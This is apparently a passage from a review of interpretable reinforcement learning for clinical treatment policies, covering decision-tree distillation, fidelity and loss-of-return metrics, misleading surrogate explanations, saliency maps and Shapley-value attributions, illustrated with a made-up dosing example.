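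Ringer and Tokic then prune the trees. Their most successful procedure runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, removes the least-used nodes, runs the policy again, and undoes the change if the score has dropped too far. It logs how each cut affects the score so that a developer can review it. On another version of the moon-landing game, the full tree earned 90% of the network's score, a tree with 116 leaves earned 52%, and a tree with 32 leaves earned 78%. Scores varied so much from one run to the next that the ranking of the smaller trees is unreliable.

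Removing rarely used branches would be risky in medicine. The procedure checks the score, but this is an average, so a branch that prevents a rare disaster may add very little to it. Ringer and Tokic also measure readability only by counting leaves. They acknowledge that a longer program with familiar terms may be easier to follow than a shorter one, and they leave tests with readers to future work.

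### Rules learned from clinical records

If nobody can experiment on patients, one option is to describe what doctors already do rather than look for the best treatment. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) learns a decision tree from clinical records, without using a reward, to imitate the doctors whose decisions they record. The tree can show a committee how current practice works, but not whether that practice is right.

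One set of records covered 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. At each visit, the doctor decided whether to order a brain scan. The algorithm begins with a single test and adds another only if this improves its predictions on patients it has not learned from. The final trees were about three tests deep. At each visit, the leaf a patient reaches gives a probability of ordering a scan, a forecast of the patient's next measurements, and a short numerical summary of the patient's history. The summary shifts the thresholds that apply at the next visit, so the rules change as the doctor learns more. For a patient with mild symptoms and a shrinking hippocampus (a part of the brain important for memory), the tree recommended further scans. Once severe dementia had made the diagnosis clear, it recommended none, which agrees with published guidance.

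The tree matched doctors' decisions only modestly well. Given one visit at which a doctor ordered a scan and one at which a doctor did not, the tree gave the first a higher probability of a scan 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network with the same information did so 59% of the time. On a second task, predicting antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive care patients, the tree reached 68% and the network 67%.

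These figures also describe a slightly different model from the one doctors would read. During training, each test combines all the inputs, but Pace and colleagues keep only the most influential one for display. The simplest version of this step lowered the share of correct predictions from 77.6% to 74.7% for scans and from 79.9% to 75.9% for antibiotics.

Five practising clinicians in the United Kingdom rated out of ten how well they could understand the decision process of each kind of policy for brain scans. The neural network scored 0.3 and POETREE 8.3. A plain tree that ignored the patient's history scored highest, at 9.3, although it was one of the least accurate policies and matched the doctors' decisions barely better than chance (53%). The clinicians rated how understandable the diagrams seemed, and nobody checked whether they had understood them correctly.

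Pace and colleagues suggest using the tree to find questionable decisions. At 8.4% of visits, the tree gave a probability of at least 90% that the doctor would order a scan, and the doctor did not order one. Some of these may be oversights. But the tree uses only a dementia score and previous scan results, so it will often leave out a good reason not to scan. A hospital should therefore treat these visits as cases to look into, not as a count of errors.

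A framework for treating low blood pressure does recommend treatment, and keeps the policy readable by saying much less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, started from 15,653 intensive care stays and considered only the hours when average blood pressure was below 65. There were four possible actions: no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both. The method works in four steps:

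1. Learn which measurements matter when judging whether two patients are alike, by seeing which ones predict the treatment that doctors chose.
2. Find the moments at which doctors gave different treatments to similar patients. An action counts as an option only if at least 20 close matches received it.
3. Group these moments into "decision regions".
4. Calculate the best action for each region. Everywhere else, leave the decision to usual practice.

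This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions, so the whole policy is a table with 19 rows, compared with 750 for the AI Clinician. The table was short enough for the researchers to list each region's average measurements, what doctors usually did, what the policy recommended, and which regions patients tended to move to next.

This table was not simplified from a more complex policy, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with doctors' current practice. They calculated three versions of the policy, each with a different reward, and used off-policy evaluation to estimate from the records how each would have performed. The three versions scored between −0.48 and −0.30, and current practice scored −0.67 (higher is better). Zhang and colleagues rightly caution that such estimates cannot show a policy to be effective or even safe, and treat them only as a reason to have people inspect it.

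The inspection was more informative than the scores. Clinicians' comments on several versions led the team to add measurements and concentrate on patients below the 65 threshold. In region 2, pressure was only slightly low and most other readings were unremarkable. Doctors tended to give vasopressors there, while two of the three versions recommended no treatment, which the team thought reasonable. In region 6, the policy recommended both drugs for patients who had already received large doses and needed a lot of oxygen. Doctors may hold back fluid from such patients because it could collect in the lungs, and the policy seemed to account too little for that risk.

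In regions 17 and 18, which contained the patients with the lowest blood pressure, two of the three versions recommended doing nothing. This is probably because many of these patients died whatever their doctors did, so the algorithm found little benefit in any treatment. A clinician who sees this recommendation in a table can reject it before it affects a patient's care. The team also read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the recommendation, hoping to learn why, but the notes recorded the doctors' plans and not their reasons.

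The policy gives no doses and covers only situations in which doctors disagree. It is also less readable than it looks, because a doctor cannot work out by hand which of the 19 regions a patient belongs to. That depends on a long list of measurements and on the grouping algorithm. Zhang and colleagues hope that, after further testing, the policy's advice could become guidelines that can be used without a computer, but somebody would first have to turn each region into criteria that staff can check at the bedside.

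### Short rules that are still unreadable

A rule is only as clear as its inputs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) offers several "interpretable" rules for the game Ms. Pac-Man, one of which begins:

7.37 + 0.000277·x₂ − 0.000194·x₄ − 0.0083·x₅ …

Five more terms follow. The rule fits on two or three lines, but it means nothing to a reader who does not know what x₅ stands for. Even a reader who knows must keep eight quantities in mind at once to see why the answer changed.

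The same difficulty is worse with images, since a test such as "pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.4" is precise but useless to a reader. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played Pong from the picture on the screen, but they gave their tree a handful of quantities extracted from the picture, such as the position and speed of the ball. Pace and colleagues did much the same with brain scans, which entered their tree as a hippocampus of below-average, average or above-average size, a description doctors understand. However, extracting these measurements is the hardest part of the work, and it happens before the tree starts, so readers can't tell from the rules if a measurement is wrong. Before fitting a tree, developers could show clinicians the list of inputs and ask which ones they could check themselves.

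### Choosing a route

A small tree is a sensible first choice when the inputs are few and familiar. On many small problems it loses little or no performance, and people can read the exact policy that the system runs. A surrogate is the better choice when a strong network already exists and small trees do much worse, or when the problem is too large for the direct methods. It is also the only choice when the hospital has bought a system that it can't retrain.

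Treatment policies often fall between these cases, because they use too many measurements for a small tree and there is no safe way to test a surrogate by letting it choose treatments. Zhang and colleagues propose giving advice only where doctors disagree, which is probably the most practical approach for now. A hospital that keeps its network but shows staff a tree has to find out how often the two disagree, and for which patients.

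## Measuring what a simpler explanation leaves out

A hospital that uses a neural network to choose actions and a decision tree to explain them to staff can start by measuring how often the two choose the same action. This rate is the usual measure of fidelity, but it can rank two explanations in the wrong order because it counts harmless and dangerous disagreements as equally bad.

### Two short rules for the made-up policy

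The three-leaf tree already matches the made-up dosing policy in every state, but suppose that a hospital wants something shorter still, a rule with a single test that staff can remember. There are two obvious candidates:

- The fluid rule: if blood pressure is low, give fluid; otherwise wait.
- The vasopressor rule: if blood pressure is low, give a vasopressor; otherwise wait.

The fluid rule differs from the policy only for patients with low blood pressure and too much fluid. These patients account for 8% of decisions, so the rule matches the policy 92% of the time. The vasopressor rule differs from the policy for patients with low blood pressure and too little fluid, who account for 20% of decisions, so it matches only 80% of the time.

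Loss of return measures what these disagreements cost. For each state, subtract the Q-value of the rule's action from the Q-value of the policy's action, then average the differences according to how often each state comes up:

loss per decision = sum over all s of share(s) × [Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, rule's action)]

fluid rule: 0.08 × (70 − 20) = 4.0

vasopressor rule: 0.20 × (80 − 72) = 1.6

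The vasopressor rule disagrees with the policy two and a half times as often and costs less than half as much.

A developer can also count matches only in critical states, where the choice of action matters most. If a state is critical when its best and worst actions differ by at least 20 points, both groups of overloaded patients qualify. The vasopressor rule matches the policy for all of them and the fluid rule for only a fifth. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and lowering it to 10 points reverses the ranking. Dry patients with low pressure then qualify too, and the fluid rule matches the policy for 73% of patients, against 33% for the vasopressor rule. Loss of return needs no cut-off, so it is the better main figure wherever the Q-values are reliable.

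| Explanation | Outcomes | Decisions matched | Matched in critical states (20-point cut-off) | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 | 72% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Fluid rule | 2 | 92% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Vasopressor rule | 2 | 80% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Full tree | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

By loss of return, the fluid rule is barely better than never treating anyone, although its match is 20 percentage points higher.

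The vasopressor rule also does better under the weights that Bastani and colleagues use in VIPER (best minus worst Q-value in each state), with 0.20 × 14 = 2.8 against 0.08 × 50 = 4.0 for the fluid rule. The gap is narrower than before because each weight is based on the worst possible mistake in that state.

### Why small errors can grow

The Q-value of a wrong action assumes that every later decision follows the original policy, but staff who use a simpler policy would repeat its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues prove that the losses at each step still add up to the total loss if they are measured in the states that the simpler policy reaches, which may differ from those in the original policy's records.

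At the original shares and without discounting, six decisions in a day would lose 24 points under the fluid rule and 9.6 under the vasopressor rule. But the shares would probably change, because the fluid rule gives more fluid to patients who already have too much, so more of them would stay overloaded. If their share doubled to 16%, with correspondingly fewer stable patients, the loss would double to 8.0 points per decision and the match would fall to 84%. A developer who checked the rule only on patients treated under the original policy would still report a 92% match and a loss of 4.0 points per decision.

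A copy's losses grow fastest with the number of steps when a single mistake can lose all later rewards. Suppose a controller earns one point for each step it keeps a pole upright, and a copy has a 1% chance at each step of dropping the pole for good. Over 10 steps, the copy loses about 0.5 points on average. Over 20 steps, it loses about 2.0, nearly four times as much, because it has twice as many chances to fail and each failure loses about twice as many points.

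This is why an algorithm that only counts mismatches has a weak guarantee, which allows the loss to grow with the square of the number of steps. With VIPER's kind of weighting, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the copy is accurate in critical states. (The proof covers a version of the method that doesn't use trees.) In the corridor example, the copy that always walks left earns nothing, but it makes only one mistake however long the corridor is, so its match gets closer to 100% as the corridor gets longer.

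### Measuring simplicity

The easiest measures of simplicity are counts. The full tree for the made-up policy has three leaves, and therefore three rules. Its depth is two, so reaching an action takes at most two tests. One test is enough in 72% of decisions, so the average is 1.28 tests. That average matters to a doctor looking up one patient, but a committee member has to read the whole tree.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure these two kinds of effort separately, using a computer in place of a reader. They write each policy as step-by-step code, then record how long the computer takes to compute one action and how much space the code takes up. Trees were simpler than neural networks when measured by time, but a small network could be simpler than a tree when measured by size, because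 a deep tree is quick to use but long to read. These measures are practical for thousands of policies, but they miss the extra time a person may need for an unfamiliar input, since a computer handles it as quickly as a familiar one.

Two rules in a list may also apply to the same patient and recommend different things. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses a method that counts such overlaps, as well as the number of rules, the conditions in each, and the cases covered by at least one rule. A short list with many overlaps may be harder to apply by hand than a longer one without them.

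A more direct test is to give people the explanation and a new situation, ask what the policy will do, and time their answers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this but warn that response times are very noisy and that answers may be easy to guess. Someone who had never seen the made-up policy could be right in 72% of decisions by always answering "wait". Gyevnar and Towers also observe that researchers overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and performance, which require no participants.

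Simplicity scores are misleading on their own. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations of prediction models by adding noise or shuffling their values, then checked whether six quality measures scored the originals higher than the damaged versions. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs did so only 32% and 35% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Selbæk and Hammer's own measure, which tests how well one can rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation, did so 97% of the time, and an established fidelity measure 98%. Developers should therefore always report an explanation's fidelity when they report its simplicity.

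### Does a readable policy have to perform worse?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be understandable. Rudin focuses mainly on data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or number of past offences, and argues that simple and complex models usually do about equally well on such data. For example, in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

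Rudin also objects to surrogates, because one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Rudin adds that if a surrogate always agreed, nobody would need the original. The made-up rules complicate the first point, since the rule that matches the original less often does less harm. But they support the underlying worry, because a doctor who knew only the rule and how often it matched wouldn't know which patients it was wrong about.

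Replies to Rudin mostly dispute how general her claim is. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats readability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose, and uses worked cases to show that every relation between accuracy and readability can arise. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives the condition for a trade-off, which is that none of the accurate models is readable. Whether this holds has to be checked for each problem.

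When the task is prediction, readable models often lose little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but only by a limited amount. Selbæk and Hammer compared models on 13 datasets by how often they ranked a positive case above a negative one. Four kinds of opaque model averaged 91.7%. A model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so that people can inspect the curves one at a time, scored 90.0%, and a linear model scored 88.3%.

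A policy can lose more, since its errors affect later states. There is one encouraging proof, for mazes. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, show that some small decision tree is always an optimal policy. For a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, its depth is at most roughly proportional to

log k + 2^d

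Doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds only a fixed number of levels. But the second term passes 1,000 at ten dimensions, so the result is little help for a policy that uses dozens of measurements. Each test in these trees also compares a weighted sum of coordinates with a threshold. Kohler and colleagues reasonably ask how anyone knows that people can read such trees.

Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks. No type of policy was best on every task. The best compromise between score and simplicity was a decision tree for Pong and a small neural network for a moon-landing game. Simplifying the moon-landing policy lowered its score only past a certain point. In Pong, only sufficiently simple policies succeeded, perhaps because simplicity keeps a policy from fitting chance patterns in its training data. None of the simple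 policies could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that tree programs match the networks they imitate and that people can edit the programs. Ringer and Tokic (2026) used the same conversion method and got more mixed results. Their tree scored the same as the network on a swimming robot (355 each) and nearly the same on the pole and cart (488 against 500), but far lower on the half-cheetah and the walking robot. On most tasks, the score fell sharply once they pruned the tree below a certain size.

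Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Kohler and colleagues count the half-cheetah task as solved at 3,000 points. Ringer and Tokic's tree easily passed that mark but scored slightly more than half as much as the network. That may be good enough for a robot that only has to keep moving, but a hospital has no such threshold, because any loss of return could mean avoidable deaths.

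A hospital usually has only an estimate from past records of a network's extra return, so it can't be sure the gain is real. This strengthens the case for a readable policy, because people can spot faults in it that an estimated score does not reveal, as with the 19-region table for low blood pressure. If the readable policy's estimated loss is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, the readable policy is the sensible choice.

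### Surrogates that match well and still mislead

A surrogate can match a policy in every recorded case and still be wrong about how the policy reaches its decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two inputs always have the same value. The model outputs yes when input 2 is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs yes when input 1 is at least zero. Their outputs always match, but someone who objects to the use of input 2 would approve of the surrogate and reject the model.

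They then tested whether such a surrogate could mislead people with relevant knowledge. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. The students looked through 37 items of information about defendants. They were clearest that a model should not use race or gender, and that it should use previous jail terms and missed court dates.

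Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built a model that used race and gender but neither of the items the students wanted. They also built three surrogates with almost the same fidelity. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one surrogate, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
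| Surrogate with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. It appeared despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Of the remaining six students, who could explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated different races, only one trusted the model.

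A surrogate can also make a model look worse than it is. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", a more accurate term than "explanations".

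The same thing could happen with a dosing policy. Suppose almost every fluid-overloaded patient in the records had been in intensive care for more than two days. A surrogate could then match a policy that uses fluid status by testing length of stay instead. The surrogate would fail in a hospital where patients become overloaded on the first day. Before relying on a surrogate, developers should therefore measure its fidelity separately for patients who are exceptions to such correlations, even if there are few of them.

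### What people prefer and what helps them predict

Even an explanation with perfect fidelity may not help its readers. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave 231 people the same policy in different formats. The policy was a decision tree of depth three that controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway. It came from a set of policies that people had specified for an earlier study, not from reinforcement learning.

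Each participant first watched a one-minute video of the car, which either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy controlled the car in both videos. Each participant then saw one of four formats: a diagram of the tree, a paragraph generated from it, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, or a program made of if-else statements.

Participants then watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence from 0.2 to 1. They answered the same questions again with the explanation in front of them. For each question, the change in score was:

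change = (confidence after × correctness after) − (confidence before × correctness before)

Correctness is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who moved from a wrong answer with confidence 0.4 to a right answer with confidence 0.8 would gain 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The total gain over four questions can range from −8 to +8.

The tree diagram helped participants most. Those who had it got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than those with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those with the basic text. Compared with the simplified-text group, the tree group's total score improved by 2.5 points more, and the program group's by 1.4 points more. Because every format contained the same rules, neither fidelity nor the number of rules could have predicted these differences.

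By contrast, participants rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one participant called it "functionally useless" for the task. But the preference for text over trees was narrower than Tambwekar and Gombolay's summary suggests. They report it only for the usefulness of the simplified text, and found no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text. They also found no effect of format on trust, possibly because little was at stake in a simulation.

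The simplified text compared more favorably with the tree and the program among people with little computing experience, and more experienced people had a weaker preference for text over programs. Only 46 participants reported any experience, and they rated it themselves, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall advantage of trees. It is still a reason for developers not to choose a format by testing it on colleagues.

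Seeing the car crash gave participants a worse attitude to using the system. It did not significantly change how useful or easy they found it, or how much the explanation improved their predictions. The same explanation could therefore have scored worse on an attitude questionnaire after a crash, even though people understood it just as well.

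## Showing which inputs drove a recommendation

A doctor at the bedside may need to know which of a patient's measurements led to the recommended dose, rather than how the whole policy works. Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the recommendation. Usually this is done by changing or hiding inputs to the original policy and measuring how the output changes, which doesn't require a simpler model. Some researchers do use a simpler model. Tan and colleagues trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to imitate their sepsis policy, then shuffled one input at a time and measured how much worse the forests predicted the doses. As with any surrogate, the scores can be misleading if the forests imitate the policy poorly.

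### Saliency maps

When the input is a picture, researchers usually show the scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. Saulières counts 32 works that use such maps to explain policies, and most of their experiments are on Atari video games.

A widely used method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur a small patch of the screen, which might make a network that plays Pong less certain where the ball is. Then they run the network again and calculate

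saliency of the patch = ½ × sum over all actions of (score before blurring − score after)²

The scores are the numbers the network gives to each action before it turns them into probabilities. Repeating this for patches across the screen produces the map. A second map does the same with the network's estimate of the expected return.

To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained one set of agents with hints, a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's next move, and another set with random pixels in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the maps for the first set clearly highlighted the hints. They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The share of students who picked the agent trained without hints as the more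 robust rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. All the students watched the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may explain part of the gain.

Because the formula adds up changes across all actions, it can highlight inputs that have little to do with the chosen action. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) describe a chess position in which white moves a bishop to trap black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so older methods highlight it. Their alternative, SARFA, combines two numbers. Δp is how far the program's relative preference for the chosen move falls when a piece is removed. K is 1 if the removal leaves its preferences among the other moves unchanged, and approaches 0 the more they change.

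saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A piece scores high only if both numbers are high. Forty experienced chess players then tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the pieces behind the program's move:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Blur method's formula (all moves) | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 25% | 102 seconds |

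Players with either of the older maps solved fewer puzzles than players with no map. Puri and colleagues describe one of these maps as marginally better than nothing, but their own figures contradict this. The study measured how well a map works as a hint, and a player can use a hint without understanding the program that produced it.

### Testing the stories people draw from the maps

People who read saliency maps usually go beyond identifying which part of the screen mattered and try to explain the agent's behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and the researchers ran further experiments for only three of the 46.

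Atrey and colleagues turned such stories into predictions. If an agent has learned to recognise something, the map should highlight it in much the same way wherever it appears. They used versions of Atari games whose contents they could rearrange, so they could move whole objects instead of smudging pixels, and they tested three stories:

- **Aiming at tunnels.** Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. When the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, the highlighting faded, and when they shifted them to the right, it grew stronger. Its strength depended heavily on where the tunnel was.
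- **Navigating by the score.** In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent did worse, by different amounts, but the highlighting followed nearly the same pattern each time.
- **Watching for nearby enemies.** Enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

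They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people then have to test by other means. The evidence covers only two games and one training method, but the conclusion is sound. It is also compatible with the success of the hint-pixel test. In Amidar, the agent's worse results showed that the score mattered, so the map correctly highlighted it, but the map couldn't show how the agent used the score. Similarly, a doctor who sees fluid status highlighted may supply a reason that the policy never learned, such as the danger of fluid collecting in the lungs.

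One response was to look for checks that don't depend on human interpretation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) notes that people still had to form and verify the hypotheses by hand in Atrey and colleagues' tests. Huber, Limmer and André ran two automatic checks on five kinds of saliency map, using 1,000 states from each of four games.

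The first check replaces what the network has learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. If a map barely changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. Most methods passed, but maps from the blur method changed too little when the output layer became random. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions, greatly improved the result, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism.

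The second check starts with the whole screen hidden and uncovers pixels in the map's order, from highest-ranked to lowest. If the ranking is right, the network's output for its original choice should recover quickly. No method did well consistently. Results depended on whether the check hid pixels with black or with random noise, and on whether it measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the chosen action. On one version of the check, random maps beat all the methods in two of the four games, until Huber and colleagues changed how some of the methods disturbed the screen.

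Saliency maps for policies are still used mainly for exploratory analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies only two earlier studies that had moved towards analysing them systematically and quantitatively.

### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time works badly when inputs act together. In the made-up dosing policy, a patient with low pressure and too much fluid gets a vasopressor. Changing either input stops the vasopressor, so both get the highest possible score. If the record held fluid status in two places and the policy acted on either, changing one would not change the recommendation, and both copies would score zero.

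Shapley values avoid this by trying every combination of inputs. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. Here the members are the n inputs, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in the set C are known. The score for input i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets C without i of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

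where |C| is the number of inputs in C. In other words, reveal the inputs one by one in every possible order, note how much the output changes when i is revealed, and take the average. The scores add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Two inputs that always have the same effect get the same score, and one that never has any effect gets zero.

A policy needs all its inputs, so somebody has to decide what v(C) means when some are missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average over the states that fit what is known, according to how often the policy visits them. For the made-up policy, the chance of a vasopressor is:

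| What is known | Chance of a vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 |
| Pressure is low | 8/28 = 0.286 |
| Patient is overloaded | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Both | 1 |

With two inputs there are only two orders to average:

low pressure: ½ × [(0.286 − 0.08) + (1 − 0.80)] = 0.20

overload: ½ × [(0.80 − 0.08) + (1 − 0.286)] = 0.72

The total is 0.92, the rise from 0.08 to 1. Overload gets most of the credit because eight in ten overloaded patients also have low pressure, so knowing that a patient is overloaded is nearly enough to predict the recommendation.

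The number of combinations doubles with each added input. The AI Clinician's 48 variables would give about 280 trillion, while Beechey and colleagues were close to the limit of exact calculation with 16 inputs, in a version of the puzzle game Minesweeper. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the scores instead. They prove that an ideally trained and sufficiently flexible network would give the exact values, but real networks only approximate them, so the explanation itself contains errors.

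### Action, predicted value or achieved return

The scores of 0.20 and 0.72 explain the choice of action. The same formula can also divide the return the policy predicts, or the return it achieves, among the inputs. Beechey and colleagues show that these explanations address different questions.

For the predicted value, v(C) is the average return predicted for patients who match the known inputs. For the achieved return, v(C) is what this patient would get if the policy chose the current action from the known inputs alone and then carried on as normal. With no known inputs, the policy would wait 72% of the time, give fluid 20% of the time and give a vasopressor 8% of the time. If the patient never comes back to this state, the return is 0.72 × 45 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.08 × 70 = 42.

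| What the scores divide up | Knowing nothing | Knowing both | Low pressure | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a vasopressor | 0.08 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.72 |
| Predicted value | 86.3 | 70 | −6.1 | −10.2 |
| Achieved return | 42 | 70 | −1.4 | +29.4 |

Both inputs lower the predicted value because patients with either problem tend to do worse. Knowing about the overload greatly raises the achieved return because it steers the policy away from giving fluid. Low pressure has a slightly negative score in the last row because, on its own, it points towards giving fluid, the worst action for this patient. A chart headed "factors behind this recommendation" could show any of these rows, and a doctor would draw different conclusions from each.

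The distinction matters because researchers have often applied Shapley values to the predicted value and read the results as an explanation of behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example from noughts and crosses. Two perfect players always draw, so the predicted value is the same in every position and every square scores zero, even when the agent must block a line or lose. Scores for the achieved return correctly credit the opponent's two marks in that line. But at a road junction where both turnings are equally short, a sign may determine which way a car turns and still add nothing to the return.

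Software can also produce meaningless scores if it treats actions as numbers. Suppose a developer codes waiting as 0, fluid as 1 and a vasopressor as 2. If half the patients who fit the known inputs should wait and half need a vasopressor, the average is 1, the code for fluid. Using the probability of each action, as in the calculation above, avoids this.

### What a clinician cannot learn from the scores

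A doctor who sees that overload contributed 0.72 can check whether the patient is overloaded, which is useful when the record may be wrong. But the scores don't show what fluid would have done. The made-up policy gives fluid a Q-value of 20 for this patient and the vasopressor 70, and the contribution scores use neither number. If fluid's Q-value were 69, the policy would still choose the vasopressor and the contribution scores would still be 0.20 and 0.72.

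The scores also can't show whether the advice is good. A badly trained policy that happened to choose the same four actions would get the same scores. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose steroid doses from 17 inputs. They used SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, to explain both the policy and doctors' usual practice. The policy chose steroids less often than doctors did. In one of the two patient groups, it chose them for 22% of patients on the first day, compared with 47% for doctors. Yet the most influential inputs were similar for both, including gender, heart rate and blood pressure. A list of influential inputs therefore gave little sign of how much the policy and the doctors disagreed, let alone which was right. The researchers treated the scores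 as a description of the policy, not as evidence of what steroids do to patients.

Averaging the scores can't describe a whole policy either. Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's contribution to the probability of an action, averaged over all the states the policy visits, is always exactly zero.

### Correlated inputs and the choice of baseline

The made-up patient's scores depend on how the calculation fills in missing inputs. The calculation above accounts for the link between low pressure and overload, but SHAP usually fills in each missing input as if it were unrelated to the known ones. Since 10% of all patients are overloaded and 28% have low pressure, the chance of a vasopressor becomes 0.10 when only low pressure is known and 0.28 when only overload is known. The score for low pressure rises from 0.20 to 0.37 and the score for overload falls from 0.72 to 0.55, although the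 patient and the policy are the same.

When inputs are correlated, the first method can even give credit to an input that the policy never uses. Suppose the policy in the earlier example ignores length of stay, and the overloaded patients are exactly those who have been in intensive care for more than two days. The first method then gives 0.20 to low pressure, 0.36 to overload and 0.36 to length of stay, because overload and length of stay carry the same information. The second method correctly gives length of stay zero, but to do so it has to compute what the policy would do for overloaded patients on their first day. No such patients exist in the data, so a neural network's output for them may be meaningless.

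Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method for this reason, and *ReShap* (2026) also averages over the states that a policy visits. The second method is a better starting point for a hospital that wants to know whether a policy uses an input it shouldn't, such as race, provided somebody checks whether the invented patients are plausible. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) report in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that the way developers encode an input also affects its score. If the made-up record listed overload as two inputs that always matched, each would get 0.36, and overload would look half as important.

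The baseline, the case with which the calculation compares the patient, can change the answer completely. Instead of an average over all decisions, a developer might pick one reference patient and fill in missing inputs from that patient's record:

| Baseline | Low pressure | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all decisions | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Stable patient | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Patient with low pressure who is dry | 0 | 1 |
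| Overloaded patient with normal pressure | 1 | 0 |

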